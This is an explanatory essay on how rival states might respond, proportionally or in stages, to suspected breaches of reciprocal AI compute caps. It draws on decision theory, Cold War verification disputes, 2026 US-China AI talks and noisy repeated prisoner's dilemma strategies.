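# Proportional and Graduated Retaliation to Suspected Breaches of Reciprocal AI Limits

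## What counts as a breach of AI limits, and the possible responses

A reciprocal limit is a restriction that a state keeps only as long as its rival keeps a comparable one, whether by treaty or by political promise. The United States and the Soviet Union put many such limits on their nuclear arsenals during the Cold War. More recently, researchers have proposed them for artificial intelligence, usually as a ceiling on how large an AI model anyone may train. No court or police force can make a great power keep its word, so enforcement depends largely on how each side reacts when the other appears to have cheated. One possible reaction is retaliation, which is proportional if its size matches the violation and graduated if it starts small and grows while the violation continues. A state will often have to choose its response before it knows what happened.

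### Two states and a cap

In a hypothetical case, two rival states, A and B, have each promised not to train any AI model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, so long as the other does the same. In spring, A's intelligence services notice that a data centre in B has been drawing an extra 140 megawatts continuously for sixty days. Shipping records suggest that about 100,000 advanced AI chips reached the site over the winter. B has declared no large training run. Nobody in A has seen the computer logs or the model, if there is one.

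The promise covers training compute, the total number of calculations (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. Developers train a model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers a little each time. A's analysts can estimate the compute used by multiplying the number of chips by the speed they achieve in practice and by the time they ran. Nvidia's H100 chip performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision usual in training, and a real run might achieve 40 per cent of that. At that rate, 100,000 H100s running for sixty days would perform about 2 × 10²⁶ operations, twice the cap.

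That figure assumes every chip was used to train the same model the whole time. If half of them were used to answer users' questions, the training run ended almost exactly at the cap. If B trained five models of equal size one after another, each stayed well below the cap. The electricity bill would be much the same in all three cases.

Limits on compute are imperfect, and their appeal is mostly practical. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, note that the size of a training run is sometimes a proxy for the risk from the resulting model, and that lawmakers had already used it in the European Union's AI Act and in an American executive order of 2023. Compute is also easier to track than ideas, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips from a narrow supply chain.

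A compute cap becomes less effective as developers learn to train equally able models with less compute. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a training run under A and B's cap could, after two years, produce a model that would once have needed nine times as much compute. If B released a surprisingly good model, A might conclude that B had cheated when B had only found better methods.

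For this reason their draft agreement, which the United States and China would lead, includes more than a cap. It would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, a far lower ceiling than the one in the example and less than the roughly 4 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model of early 2025. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would have to declare a run, get approval and accept monitoring. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, outside an inspected facility. (At the speed assumed above, 16 of them would need about five years to reach 10²⁴.) States would also stop research that advances AI towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability at every mental task) or that makes the rest of the agreement harder to verify. Inspectors would rely on interviews and whistleblowers to check this, since they would be monitoring perhaps tens of thousands of people, whose ideas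 can't be detected from power use.

### Four kinds of breach

Some breaches are clear, as when B announces a model that took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, or inspectors find the records of one. Scher and colleagues separate covert violations, which inspection and intelligence work should uncover, from overt ones, which monitoring cannot prevent. After an overt breach, A can decide how to respond without first investigating whether the breach occurred.

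The sixty days of heavy power use are a factually ambiguous breach. Both sides agree that a run of 2 × 10²⁶ would violate the cap, but they disagree about whether one took place, or A simply does not know. Power use is poor evidence of such a run. Scher and Thiergart think it would be difficult to tell from power consumption what chips are doing when a well-resourced state is trying to hide it, though brief access to the code would help. They also expect a cheating state to spread its training over many smaller sites, of perhaps 5,000 chips each. If they are right, one enormous and visible data centre is slightly reassuring, because a state hiding a training run would probably not use one. However, B may have used it because it did not expect anyone to look.

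A can learn more from the chip deliveries, since they put an upper bound on what B could have done. Scher and Thiergart propose a remedy that starts from the same idea. B would keep a register of everything its chips did, inspectors would re-run a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, and B would then show that too few unexplained chip-hours remained for a forbidden run. But building such a data centre would take a good deal of trust, and A and B have little trust in each other.

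Two states can also agree on the facts but disagree about whether they amount to a breach. Suppose B opens its logs, which show 9 × 10²⁵ operations of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large amount of data, and 6 × 10²⁵ of post-training, in which developers refine its skills and behaviour. B says that each stage was under the cap. A adds the stages together and says that the model used one and a half times the cap. Neither is lying, because the drafters wrote "train" without settling whether post-training counts, or whether a new model built on an old one inherits the old one's total. Disputes like this seem likely to be common in AI, because the methods change faster than diplomats can write definitions. Scher and Thiergart concentrate on pre-training but allow that a future agreement may need to cover post-training and inference, the running of a finished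 model.

The remaining kind of breach is partial or technical. For example, B's run might exceed the limit by two per cent after a hardware fault forces a restart, B might declare a permitted run ten days late, or a university might have 20 chips where the rule allows 16. These are real violations, but they give almost no advantage. A may still care, because a late declaration could be carelessness or a test of what A will tolerate.

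A case can move from one kind to another as A learns more. If the facts are unclear and B lets inspectors into the data centre, the inspection may reveal a clear breach, lead A to apologise, or start a new argument about what the rule means. A response that suits a clear breach may be indefensible against a technical one, and A may not find out which it faced until after it has acted.

### From a private question to withdrawal

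A can always wait and keep watching. If it decides to act, it has roughly nine options, which the table lists from mildest to most severe.

| Response | What A does | What comes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Private query | Asks B in confidence what the site was doing | Costs little, but tells B that A is watching |
| Inspection demand | Asks to see the chips, the logs or both | B may refuse for innocent reasons, since logs contain secrets |
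| Public accusation | Publishes its estimate | Both governments find it harder to back down, and A may expose its sources |
| Preparation to resume | Sets aside chips and staff for a run above the cap, without starting it | A still complies, though B may now see suspicious deliveries of its own |
| Partial suspension | Starts one run above the cap and observes everything else | A can go back to the cap afterwards |
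| Full suspension | Stops observing the cap until B returns to it | The agreement survives on paper |
| Cross-domain penalty | Imposes tariffs or export controls, for instance | The cost falls partly on people who had nothing to do with the run |
| Sabotage | Damages the data centre or its software | B may treat it as an attack |
| Withdrawal | Leaves the agreement for good | B is free of the cap too, and inspections end |

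The order is only approximate. A small tariff is milder than full suspension, and quiet preparations may frighten B more than a loud accusation would. Sabotage is more violent than withdrawal, but A may sabotage a data centre to try to save the limit. If A withdraws, it gives up on the limit and loses most of its ability to see what B is doing. Scher and colleagues recognise that leaders who suspect a secret project would have to weigh the danger that it succeeds despite the agreement against the danger of ending the agreement and racing to build superintelligence themselves.

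Their own sequence of enforcement measures is shorter. It starts with diplomacy and economic sanctions, and states could then disrupt the offender's AI development. This seems to fit a large coalition facing a smaller state better than it fits A and B. In the draft, the coalition depends on the United States and China, so if either is the suspect, the other would have to enforce the limits without its most important partner.

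Several adjectives describe these responses, and people often use them as if they were interchangeable.

- A proportional response matches the violation in size.
- A graduated response is a series of measures that starts small and grows if the violation continues.
- An in-kind response suspends one's own observance of the same limit, or of a comparable one in the same agreement.
- A cross-domain response answers in another field, such as trade.
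- An offsetting response aims only to cancel the advantage that the violator gained.
- A punitive response aims to leave the violator worse off than if it had complied.

More than one of these terms can apply to the same response. If A answers B's run with a single run of 2 × 10²⁶ operations and then returns to the cap, its response is in-kind and, by the most obvious measure, proportional. It is offsetting only if A gains as much from its run as B did, which may not happen if one side has better methods. If A instead bans chip sales to B for five years, the response is cross-domain and probably punitive, but A could still call it proportional by arguing that the ban matches the value of the model B now has. Whether a response is proportional depends on what it is measured against, and the size of the overshoot, the advantage gained and the harm to A can give very different answers. Whether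 A should stop at offsetting is an old argument in arms control, where the strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what a state should do once it has detected a violation.

### Where the United States and China stand

A and B are invented and so far have no real counterparts. The United States and China, the two countries that lead in AI, have begun to talk about it. They held a first official dialogue in Geneva in May 2024, and later that year Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, published ahead of the talks of autumn 2026, called this the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries up to then. The Geneva dialogue did not continue after the change of administration in Washington. In May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to open a new one,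 more than two years after the last (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*).

Its first session took place in September, during the week of Xi's visit to Washington. Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the American side proposed that the two countries notify each other of AI incidents that bear on national security. That week Trump wrote of AI, "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and added that this was China's position too. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, had meanwhile asked the UN Security Council for something closer to a reciprocal limit. He proposed starting with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, and then creating ways for governments to verify each other's commitments.

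The summit produced the dialogue and the incident channel. The two governments' announcements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026), promise an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a line for incidents. They are nearly identical, except that the American one uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI in general. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the leaders parted without a formal agreement on AI. A week earlier, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) had judged in *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous* that neither country was ready to slow down.

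The channel is the closest existing option for A's private query, but it is a poor fit. On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing it as a plan, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Its purpose was rapid warning of serious incidents, so it would be awkward to use it to raise a suspicion about a data centre.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). Trump gave no details, while China referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). Bessent said in an interview that the leaders wanted a human involved in any major military operation, but he also insisted that American laboratories had to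 keep their lead (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Three days before the summit, the Commerce Department had tightened China's access to advanced chips. Neither government has explained how the military understanding would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

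As of 5 December 2026, the United States and China have published no binding limit on AI development, so neither has had to decide how to respond to a breach of one. Accounts of how they would respond are proposals and projections, and the evidence for them has to come from other fields, chiefly game theory, nuclear and missile treaties, trade disputes and past uses of military pressure applied in steps.

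## How strong the evidence must be before a state retaliates

State A can get the data centre wrong in two ways. It can retaliate for a training run that never took place, or it can do nothing while B trains a forbidden model. Decision theory has a simple rule for weighing one mistake against the other. Let p be the probability that B really broke the cap, C_f the cost of retaliating wrongly, and C_m the cost of failing to respond to a real breach. If A retaliates, it expects to lose (1 − p) × C_f, because retaliation is a mistake only if B is innocent. If A holds back, it expects to lose p × C_m. Retaliation is therefore the better choice when

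p > C_f / (C_f + C_m)

If the harm from wrongful retaliation (C_f) equals the harm from a missed breach (C_m), A should retaliate once a breach is more likely than not. If C_f is nine times C_m, A should wait until it is 90 per cent sure. Both are hard to quantify. C_f includes damage to the agreement and to A's reputation, and the risk that B retaliates in turn. C_m includes whatever B gains from the model and whatever it learns about A's willingness to ignore breaches.

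### One alarm, then two

Suppose A initially thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that the site is in breach. Its monitoring system raises an alarm for 90 per cent of real breaches, but also for 10 per cent of innocent sites. Out of 1,000 such sites, 50 would be in breach, and 45 of those would set off the alarm. Another 95 alarms would come from the 950 innocent sites. Only 45 of the 140 alarms, or about 32 per cent, would therefore come from real breaches. An official who hears that the system detects 90 per cent of breaches may treat an alarm as near proof, even though the site is still about twice as likely to be innocent as in breach.

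If a second, independent system with the same error rates also raises an alarm, the probability of a breach rises to about 81 per cent. If it does not, the probability falls back to 5 per cent, A's original estimate.

The threshold depends on how much harm the response would do if B were innocent. Demanding an inspection would do little, so A might demand one when the probability of a breach is 10 per cent. Suspending the cap would do much more, so A might want 50 per cent for that. After one alarm, at 32 per cent, A can justify the demand but not the suspension. The inspection then gives A the further evidence it needs to decide whether to go on. The best argument for graduated responses is that early evidence is usually weak and a small first step can improve it.

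Tucker (2001) proposes a similar idea in *The “Yellow Rain” Controversy*, a study of a disputed Cold War accusation. Tucker would accept a "preponderance of evidence", the standard in civil lawsuits, for voicing concern or seeking an inspection, but would ask for something closer to criminal proof before other governments impose sanctions. A preponderance means a probability above 50 per cent, a far stricter threshold than 10 per cent. The thresholds may differ because a mistaken public allegation does more harm than a mistaken private question.

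The most important assumption in this calculation is that the two alarms are independent. If an innocent cause that sets off one alarm has an even chance of setting off the other, the probability of a breach after two alarms is only about 46 per cent, and A can no longer justify suspension. If every innocent cause and every real breach sets off either both alarms or neither, the second alarm adds no evidence.

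The starting estimate also matters. An official who initially put the chance of a breach at 1 per cent would raise it to 8 per cent after one alarm, while a colleague who started at 20 per cent would raise it to 69 per cent. They could agree about the evidence and still disagree about whether to retaliate. The error rates must also be estimated, usually from past cases in which someone eventually learned whether a breach had occurred.

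### Yellow rain

In September 1981, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced in Berlin that the Soviet Union and its allies had been using mould toxins as weapons in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. If so, Moscow had violated both the Geneva Protocol of 1925 and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972.

Most of the witnesses were Hmong, a people from the hills of Laos whom the CIA had recruited to fight during the Vietnam War. Refugees described aircraft releasing an oily yellow liquid that sounded like rain on the roofs, followed by vomiting, bleeding and death. By the end of 1981, their accounts added up to 260 attacks and at least 6,500 deaths in Laos alone. The United States had first protested privately, in 1979. When the accused governments rejected the protests, it took the matter to Congress and the United Nations. UN investigators never got access to the alleged sites.

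The question then seemed settled in 1981, when a University of Minnesota laboratory reported finding trichothecenes, a family of mould toxins, on leaves from Cambodia. In a February 1982 estimate, American intelligence agencies conceded that they had no scientific proof of the Soviet role but called the case "thoroughly convincing".

A month earlier, a British government scientist had examined a sample under a microscope and found it was mostly pollen. American officials suggested that the Soviets had added the pollen to help the poison lodge in people's lungs. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, offer the simpler explanation that the yellow spots were wild honeybee droppings. In March 1984, Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, and two bee specialists watched a swarm in Thailand drop hundreds of thousands of such spots over an acre or more. The bees were flying almost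 too high to see. In 1976, Chinese villagers had mistaken a similar shower for poison from aircraft.

The other evidence weakened too. An American army laboratory tested 251 environmental samples and found no trichothecenes. British scientists found none in about 70 samples, and neither laboratory could confirm the highest reading from Minnesota. An internal American report later listed 24 positive results among 146 supposedly unexposed controls. From 1983, a team from the State and Defense Departments interviewed the refugees again. One man who had claimed to see attacks now said he had only heard about them. A resistance leader who had lived for eight years on the mountain where most of the attacks in Laos supposedly happened had never seen one. The US government did not publish the team's doubts.

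Defenders of the charge had some answers. Tucker recounts that a naval researcher found the toxins can vanish from a leaf in under a week, which might explain the failed tests. Meselson and Robinson reply that the pure toxins are stable and that nobody has shown them decaying in the conditions in which the laboratories kept the samples. Tucker also leaves open the possibility that Vietnamese or Laotian forces used some other chemical, which could be true even though bees account for the yellow spots very well. The American government stood by its accusation in Reagan's 1987 *National Security Decision Directive 260* and had not retracted it when Tucker wrote in 2001.

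The many weak pieces of evidence were not independent, so together they did not make as strong a case as officials had believed. Nearly all the accounts from Laos came from two refugee camps that former Hmong officers ran, the same refugees handed over the samples, and almost all the positive tests came from one laboratory. Interpreters had also picked out refugees who said they had witnessed attacks, so the interviewers never met the people who would have disagreed.

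### The 150-kiloton limit

The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 banned underground nuclear tests larger than 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. The United States and the Soviet Union said they were observing it, although neither ratified it until 1990. Throughout the 1980s the American government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations.

The dispute was about geology. American monitors measured seismic waves at distant stations and converted their strength into an explosive yield, using a formula they had derived mainly from tests in Nevada. Hot rock deep under Nevada absorbs much of a wave's energy. The rock under the Soviet site in Kazakhstan absorbs less, so the same bomb produces a stronger signal there. *The Politics of Verification* (van der Vink and Paine, 1993) shows how large the error can be with an American example, an 80-kiloton explosion in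 Alaska in 1965 for which the Nevada formula gave an estimate of 300 kilotons.

In 1977 the Air Force's scientific panel agreed unanimously that estimates of Soviet nuclear test yields should be lowered, but it recommended a correction only about half as large as the seismic data suggested, because it wanted to be fairly sure of never underestimating a Soviet test. As a result, legal tests near the limit would often look illegal. A state that fears missing a breach can reasonably lower its threshold for acting. But if its scientists have already biased their estimates toward finding a breach for the same reason, the state counts that fear twice, and the official who reads the estimate may not know this.

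The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argued that the correction was political, and that the Carter administration had adjusted the estimates to avoid challenging Moscow, turning apparent 300-kiloton tests into legal ones. The Alaskan explosion is a good reason to doubt this, since it had revealed the problem more than ten years earlier. Evernden and Marsh (1987), in *Yields of US and Soviet Nuclear Tests*, blamed the neglect of geology for false claims of Soviet cheating. Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded in 1988 that the Soviet tests were consistent with compliance, as quoted in a document from the Federation of American Scientists.

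Seismic measurement still left some uncertainty. Officials described it as accurate within a factor of two, meaning that 95 per cent of measurements of a 150-kiloton explosion would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defense Department witnesses told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons might have been 300. Van der Vink and Paine answer that a 300-kiloton explosion would measure that low less than once in 40 times. A state that cheated could not count on a low reading, because a 200-kiloton test might just as easily be measured at 250.

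Monitors could also have reduced the random error by combining different kinds of seismic wave. If n independent methods each have an uncertainty factor of 2, the combined factor is 2 raised to the power 1/√n. Three methods reduce it to about 1.5, so the range for a 150-kiloton test narrows to between 100 and 225 kilotons. Averaging reduces the random errors only because they are independent, and it would not correct a wrong assumption about the rock.

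Reagan wanted to replace distant seismometers with a cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and the speed at which it shortens indicates the yield. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, the two countries tried out their methods on one explosion in Nevada and another in Kazakhstan. In Nevada the American cables reportedly measured an American bomb at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit, but the State Department declared the test within it. The Soviet news agency TASS said that distant Soviet seismometers had recorded the planned 140 kilotons. The Nevada test showed that a compliant state could look like a violator even with instruments next to the bomb, though one explosion couldn't prove which method was better. In 1990 the Bush administration dropped the word "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" violations. The Center for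 Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017) credits the success of the joint experiments with leading to ratification that December.

### A real violation with little response

While Washington pressed these two charges, the Soviet Union was running a huge, illegal biological weapons programme. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Soviet leaders approved a new generation of the programme in about 1972, the year of the treaty that banned such weapons. Scientists working under cover of a civilian organisation, Biopreparat, used genetic engineering to make bacteria and viruses more useful in war.

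The treaty gave other states little chance of catching violators. CISSM, a security studies centre at the University of Maryland, notes that the American and Soviet negotiators had dropped on-site verification and a ban on research from the British draft. The Defense Intelligence Agency considered peaceful and military disease research almost impossible to tell apart, since a vaccine maker and a weapons maker both need to know how infectious a germ is.

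In April 1979 anthrax broke out in Sverdlovsk, near a military laboratory that American analysts already suspected. Their *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk* found a "high probability" that the laboratory still had an active weapons programme. The State Department dissented because it saw evidence of weapons stocks but not enough evidence of current production. In March 1980 the American embassy privately asked Moscow for an explanation. The Soviet reply, translated in the *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980), blamed contaminated meat and denied any breach. A Soviet official complained that the contents of the ambassador's meeting had reached the press within a day.

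Little came of it. The CIA's *CBW SIG Issues*, which also covers the toxin charges, still listed how to proceed on Soviet compliance as an open question. Moscow had supplied a two-and-a-half-page report by 1988, according to a State Department (1988) cable. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the Soviet Union had broken the treaty. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* reported that Russian and American researchers later traced the outbreak to spores that had escaped from the laboratory and killed 68 people.

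More certainty might not have changed much, because an in-kind response would have meant rebuilding germ weapons that the United States had given up in 1969 and then destroyed. The threshold rule for when to respond assumes that a state has a useful response available. The failed yellow rain accusation may also have weakened the well-founded one about Sverdlovsk. The Reagan administration made both part of the same case, and *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts, 2001) says that the failure led many allies to stop trusting American evidence.

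### Deciding how much doubt to accept

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission with the SALT I agreements of 1972, which limited missiles and missile defences. Officials from both sides could use it to raise suspicions in private and ask for explanations. In 1973, the United States asked about new Soviet silos that looked as if they might hold extra missiles. The Soviets said the silos were for launch control, and further American observation supported this. The Soviets also stopped using an air-defence radar during missile tests after the United States questioned the practice, and neither side had to admit to anything.

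The commission could not rule on who was right, so it worked only while both governments wanted a solution. It also covered only the SALT agreements. The test-ban treaty provided for an exchange of geological data and known yields that would have helped correct the American formula, but required it only on ratification. The exchange took place in June 1988, twelve years after the limit took effect.

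By then Washington was publishing formal judgments on Soviet compliance. Directive 260 graded Soviet conduct as a violation, a likely violation, a potential violation or ambiguous. In one case it called the evidence "insufficient fully to assess compliance" but still concluded that the Soviets had "probably" broken the rule. It attached no probabilities to these terms. Officials settled the grades in the White House. In a *Memorandum* of February 1987, Kraemer, Linhard and Brooks referred to the national security adviser's "decisions" on the findings and did not thank any laboratory for them.

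The political scientist Nancy Gallagher has argued that politics also determines how much verification is enough. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) applies Gallagher's history of nuclear verification to AI. Instruments have measurable limits, but governments decide how much of the remaining risk to accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a complete test ban and the United States asked for seven, but neither government based its number on seismology.

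The 150-kiloton dispute is stronger evidence for her view. The Nixon and Ford administrations thought a factor-of-two uncertainty was acceptable because they expected to detect any sustained cheating and saw little military value in a single oversized test. The Reagan administration considered the same uncertainty unacceptable. In 1988 its arms control director explained the finding of likely violations by saying that the United States could not verify compliance beyond reasonable doubt, which wrongly treated a lack of proof of compliance as evidence of a violation.

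Still, a state can't wait for perfect evidence. Douglas Feith, a former Reagan official whom Tucker quotes, says that "the world is not a courtroom" and that demanding proof would let violators go unpunished. Tucker accepts that a government may have to act on incomplete evidence, as long as the doubt comes from the limits of good methods and not from careless ones.

### Signals of an AI breach

A's evidence against B has similar weaknesses. The power use and chip deliveries at B's data centre could be for permitted work, and some of the chips might be replacing old ones. Servers around the world could locate future chips by timing their replies, though Scher and Thiergart warn that someone who extracted a chip's secret key could fake its replies.

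A could learn more from network traffic. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange updates to it, while answering questions in text requires much less communication. Scher and Thiergart suggest connecting chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast links inside each group and very slow ones outside. If B accepted that design, it would struggle to explain heavy traffic between groups. Without that design, B could say that heavy traffic came from training a model below the cap.

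An informant may know what a run was for, which a power meter cannot show. Scher and Thiergart expect interviews and whistleblower programmes to work well. But an engineer might have seen only part of the project, or might resent an employer or want asylum. Many Hmong refugees thought helping American interviewers would get them to the West, and the interviewers made it obvious what they hoped to hear.

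A surprisingly capable model is weaker evidence of a breach because it may have an innocent explanation, such as better training methods. Another is that the model reasons for longer when it answers, which Daley points out can add new capabilities without another training run.

A should be careful about treating these signals as independent evidence of a breach. If B launches a successful AI service, its power use and chip imports will both rise, so one innocent cause can produce both signals. High power use combined with unusual network traffic would be stronger evidence, because the service would account for the power use but not much of the traffic.

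The number of sites also matters. Suppose A thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that B is cheating at exactly one of 100 data centres, each equally likely. The starting probability for any particular site is then only 0.05 per cent, and two independent alarms at that site raise it to about 4 per cent, which is too low even for the inspection demand in the earlier example. If B is complying everywhere, there is still a 63 per cent chance that at least one site sets off both alarms. Routine inspections, which need no accusation, would help, although B would worry about what else the inspectors might learn.

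The 90 and 10 per cent in these calculations are invented. The two states could replace them with real figures by carrying out training runs of known size and checking how often each other's monitors judged them correctly, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear explosions in 1988.

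## Tit-for-tat and its more forgiving versions when signals are wrong

However carefully A and B calibrate their monitors, A will sometimes see a breach that never happened. The two states will be judging each other for years, so A needs a policy that keeps working even when one side retaliates by mistake. Game theorists have compared such policies since about 1980, mostly in a simple model called the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

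In each round, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate (here, to keep the cap) or to defect (to exceed it). If both cooperate, each gets the reward R, worth 3 points. If both defect, each gets the punishment P, worth 1. If only one defects, the defector gets the temptation payoff T, worth 5, and the other gets the sucker's payoff S, worth 0. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, since 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. If they play only once and care only about their own points, both will defect and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by cooperating.

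When the game is repeated, each player can respond to the other's earlier moves. The best-known policy is tit-for-tat: cooperate in the first round, then copy the other side's last observed move. It is about the simplest form of proportional, in-kind retaliation. Suppose B uses it and A defects once. A gains 2 points (5 instead of 3), but when it goes back to cooperating in the next round, B retaliates and A loses 3 (0 instead of 3). With these payoffs, A gains nothing on average by cheating as long as the chance of another round is at least two in three.

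### Why tit-for-tat won Axelrod's tournaments

Around 1980, the political scientist Robert Axelrod invited people to submit computer programs to play this game against each other. The first tournament had 14 entries, and tit-for-tat won. Axelrod published the results and held a second tournament with 63 entries, which tit-for-tat also won. This time the entrants did not know how long the matches would be, so nobody could plan to defect in the last round.

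Tit-for-tat never finishes a match ahead of its opponent, because it never defects more often than the opponent does. It won Axelrod's tournaments on total score, by doing well with the many programs that would cooperate. Axelrod argued that it succeeded because it never defected first, retaliated at once, went back to cooperating as soon as the other side did, and was simple enough for opponents to understand.

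The program that ran Axelrod's second tournament is lost, but the 63 entries survive. Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament*, got the entries working and ran the contest 25,000 times. Tit-for-tat won 63 per cent of the reruns and an entry by Otto Borufsen won 31 per cent, so Axelrod could easily have announced a different winner. Borufsen's program behaves much like tit-for-tat but can also break out of a run of alternating retaliation.

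The contest was also unusually cooperative because many entrants, knowing that tit-for-tat had won the first time, wrote programs that would cooperate with it. On average, the programs in the reruns cooperated in 75 per cent of their moves.

Knight and colleagues then reversed 1 per cent of all moves at random. Cooperation fell to 65 per cent and tit-for-tat dropped out of the top ten, while Borufsen's program came tenth. The researchers call this a slightly unfair test, since many entrants would have planned for errors if the rules had mentioned them, but a little noise is enough to change which policy looks best.

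### How one false alarm starts a spiral

The table follows A and B when both use tit-for-tat and A twice mistakes cooperation for defection.

| Round | A's move | B's move | What A believes B did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperated |
| 2 | Cooperates | Cooperates | Defected (first error) |
| 3 | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperated |
| 4 | Cooperates | Defects | Defected |
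| 5 | Defects | Cooperates | Defected (second error) |
| 6 | Defects | Defects | Defected |
| 7 | Defects | Defects | Defected |

In round 3, A retaliates for a defection that B never made. B sees A's move as unprovoked and retaliates in round 4. A has already returned to cooperating by then, so it treats B's move as a new offence. This is a retaliation spiral, even though both sides are still following their policy of copying what they saw. They alternate between 5 and 0 points, averaging 2.5 each. After the second error, both defect in every round and get 1 point each, until another error gets them out. *Include noise*, from the manual for the widely used simulation package Axelrod-Python, gives a similar example in which the errors are accidental changes of move.

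The long-run average follows from counting what each error does. When both sides are cooperating, any error starts the alternation. During the alternation, the next error is equally likely to restore cooperation or to bring about mutual defection, depending on which move someone misreads. When both are defecting, any error starts the alternation again. In the long run, the pair spend a quarter of their time cooperating, half of it alternating and a quarter of it defecting:

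¼ × 3 + ½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 1 = 2.25

They could do equally well by tossing coins.

This result does not depend on the error rate, which affects only how soon the decline comes. Molander (1985), in *The Optimal Level of Generosity in a Selfish, Uncertain Environment*, showed that tit-for-tat deteriorates drastically at arbitrarily low levels of noise. If each side misreads 1 per cent of the other's moves, the first error comes after about 50 rounds on average. That is about 50 years if A and B judge each other annually, or just under a year if they do so weekly. At the 10 per cent error rates of the alarm system in the earlier example, the first error would come after about five rounds.

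The 2.25 figure also depends on false alarms and missed breaches being equally common. Signorino (1996), in *Simulating International Cooperation under Uncertainty*, found that false alarms set off retaliation between players who respond quickly. Missed breaches can end it, because one side wrongly believes the other has resumed cooperating, but they also make cheating easier. If false alarms are three times as common as missed breaches, two tit-for-tat players average only about 1.7 points. If there are only false alarms, they end up defecting permanently. Under tit-for-tat, a bias towards false alarms like the one in the American seismic estimates would make the spirals of retaliation worse.

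### How much A can forgive

One remedy is generous tit-for-tat, in which A always answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection with probability q. If q is too high, B can gain by cheating.

B might cheat once and then go back to cooperating. It gains T − R and then faces retaliation with probability 1 − q, which would cost it R − S. Cheating once does not pay if

(1 − q)(R − S) ≥ T − R, or q ≤ 1 − (T − R)/(R − S)

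B might instead defect all the time. A would then cooperate in a fraction q of the rounds, and B would average qT + (1 − q)P. This is no better than cooperating if

q ≤ (R − P)/(T − P)

A has to satisfy both conditions, so the largest share of defections it can safely forgive is min{1 − (T − R)/(R − S), (R − P)/(T − P)}. With T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, the first limit is one third and the second is one half, so A can forgive at most one defection in three. At that rate B would break even by cheating once, so A should forgive slightly less often, and even less often if the relationship may end soon.

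If both sides forgive a third of the defections they see, a false alarm leads to retaliation with probability 2/3, to counter-retaliation with probability 4/9, and so on, for an average total of two retaliations across both sides. At an error rate of 1 per cent, the players would average about 2.98 points, compared with 2.25 under ordinary tit-for-tat. Molander concluded that a player could repair the damage from noise in this way without risking exploitation. In 1992 Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund let randomised policies compete in a simulation with errors, where successful policies became more common over time. Grim (1996) notes that tit-for-tat eventually gave way to a more generous version.

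A government probably wouldn't decide at random whether to punish a breach, because its public would want to know why it forgave one violation and answered an identical one. But where responses can vary in size, a state could get much the same effect by answering every apparent breach at two-thirds strength. If B did the same, each response would be smaller than the last and the exchange would die out.

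Tit-for-two-tats involves no randomness. A retaliates only after two defections in a row, so a single false alarm has no effect. But B can defect every other round without ever facing retaliation. B would then average 4 points, more than it could get by cooperating, and A would average 1.5. Similarly, a state that always ignored a first violation would give the other a reason to commit isolated violations repeatedly.

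A player using win-stay-lose-shift, also called Pavlov, repeats its last move if it got 3 or 5 points and changes it if it got 0 or 1. Suppose both players use this policy and A wrongly believes that B defected. A switches to defection and gets 5 points, so it defects again. B got 0, so it also switches to defection. Both now get 1, so both switch back and cooperation resumes. The policy recovers quickly from this error but is weak against a constant defector, because A returns to cooperation every second round. The defector alternates between 5 and 1 points, averaging 3, which is what it would get from mutual cooperation.

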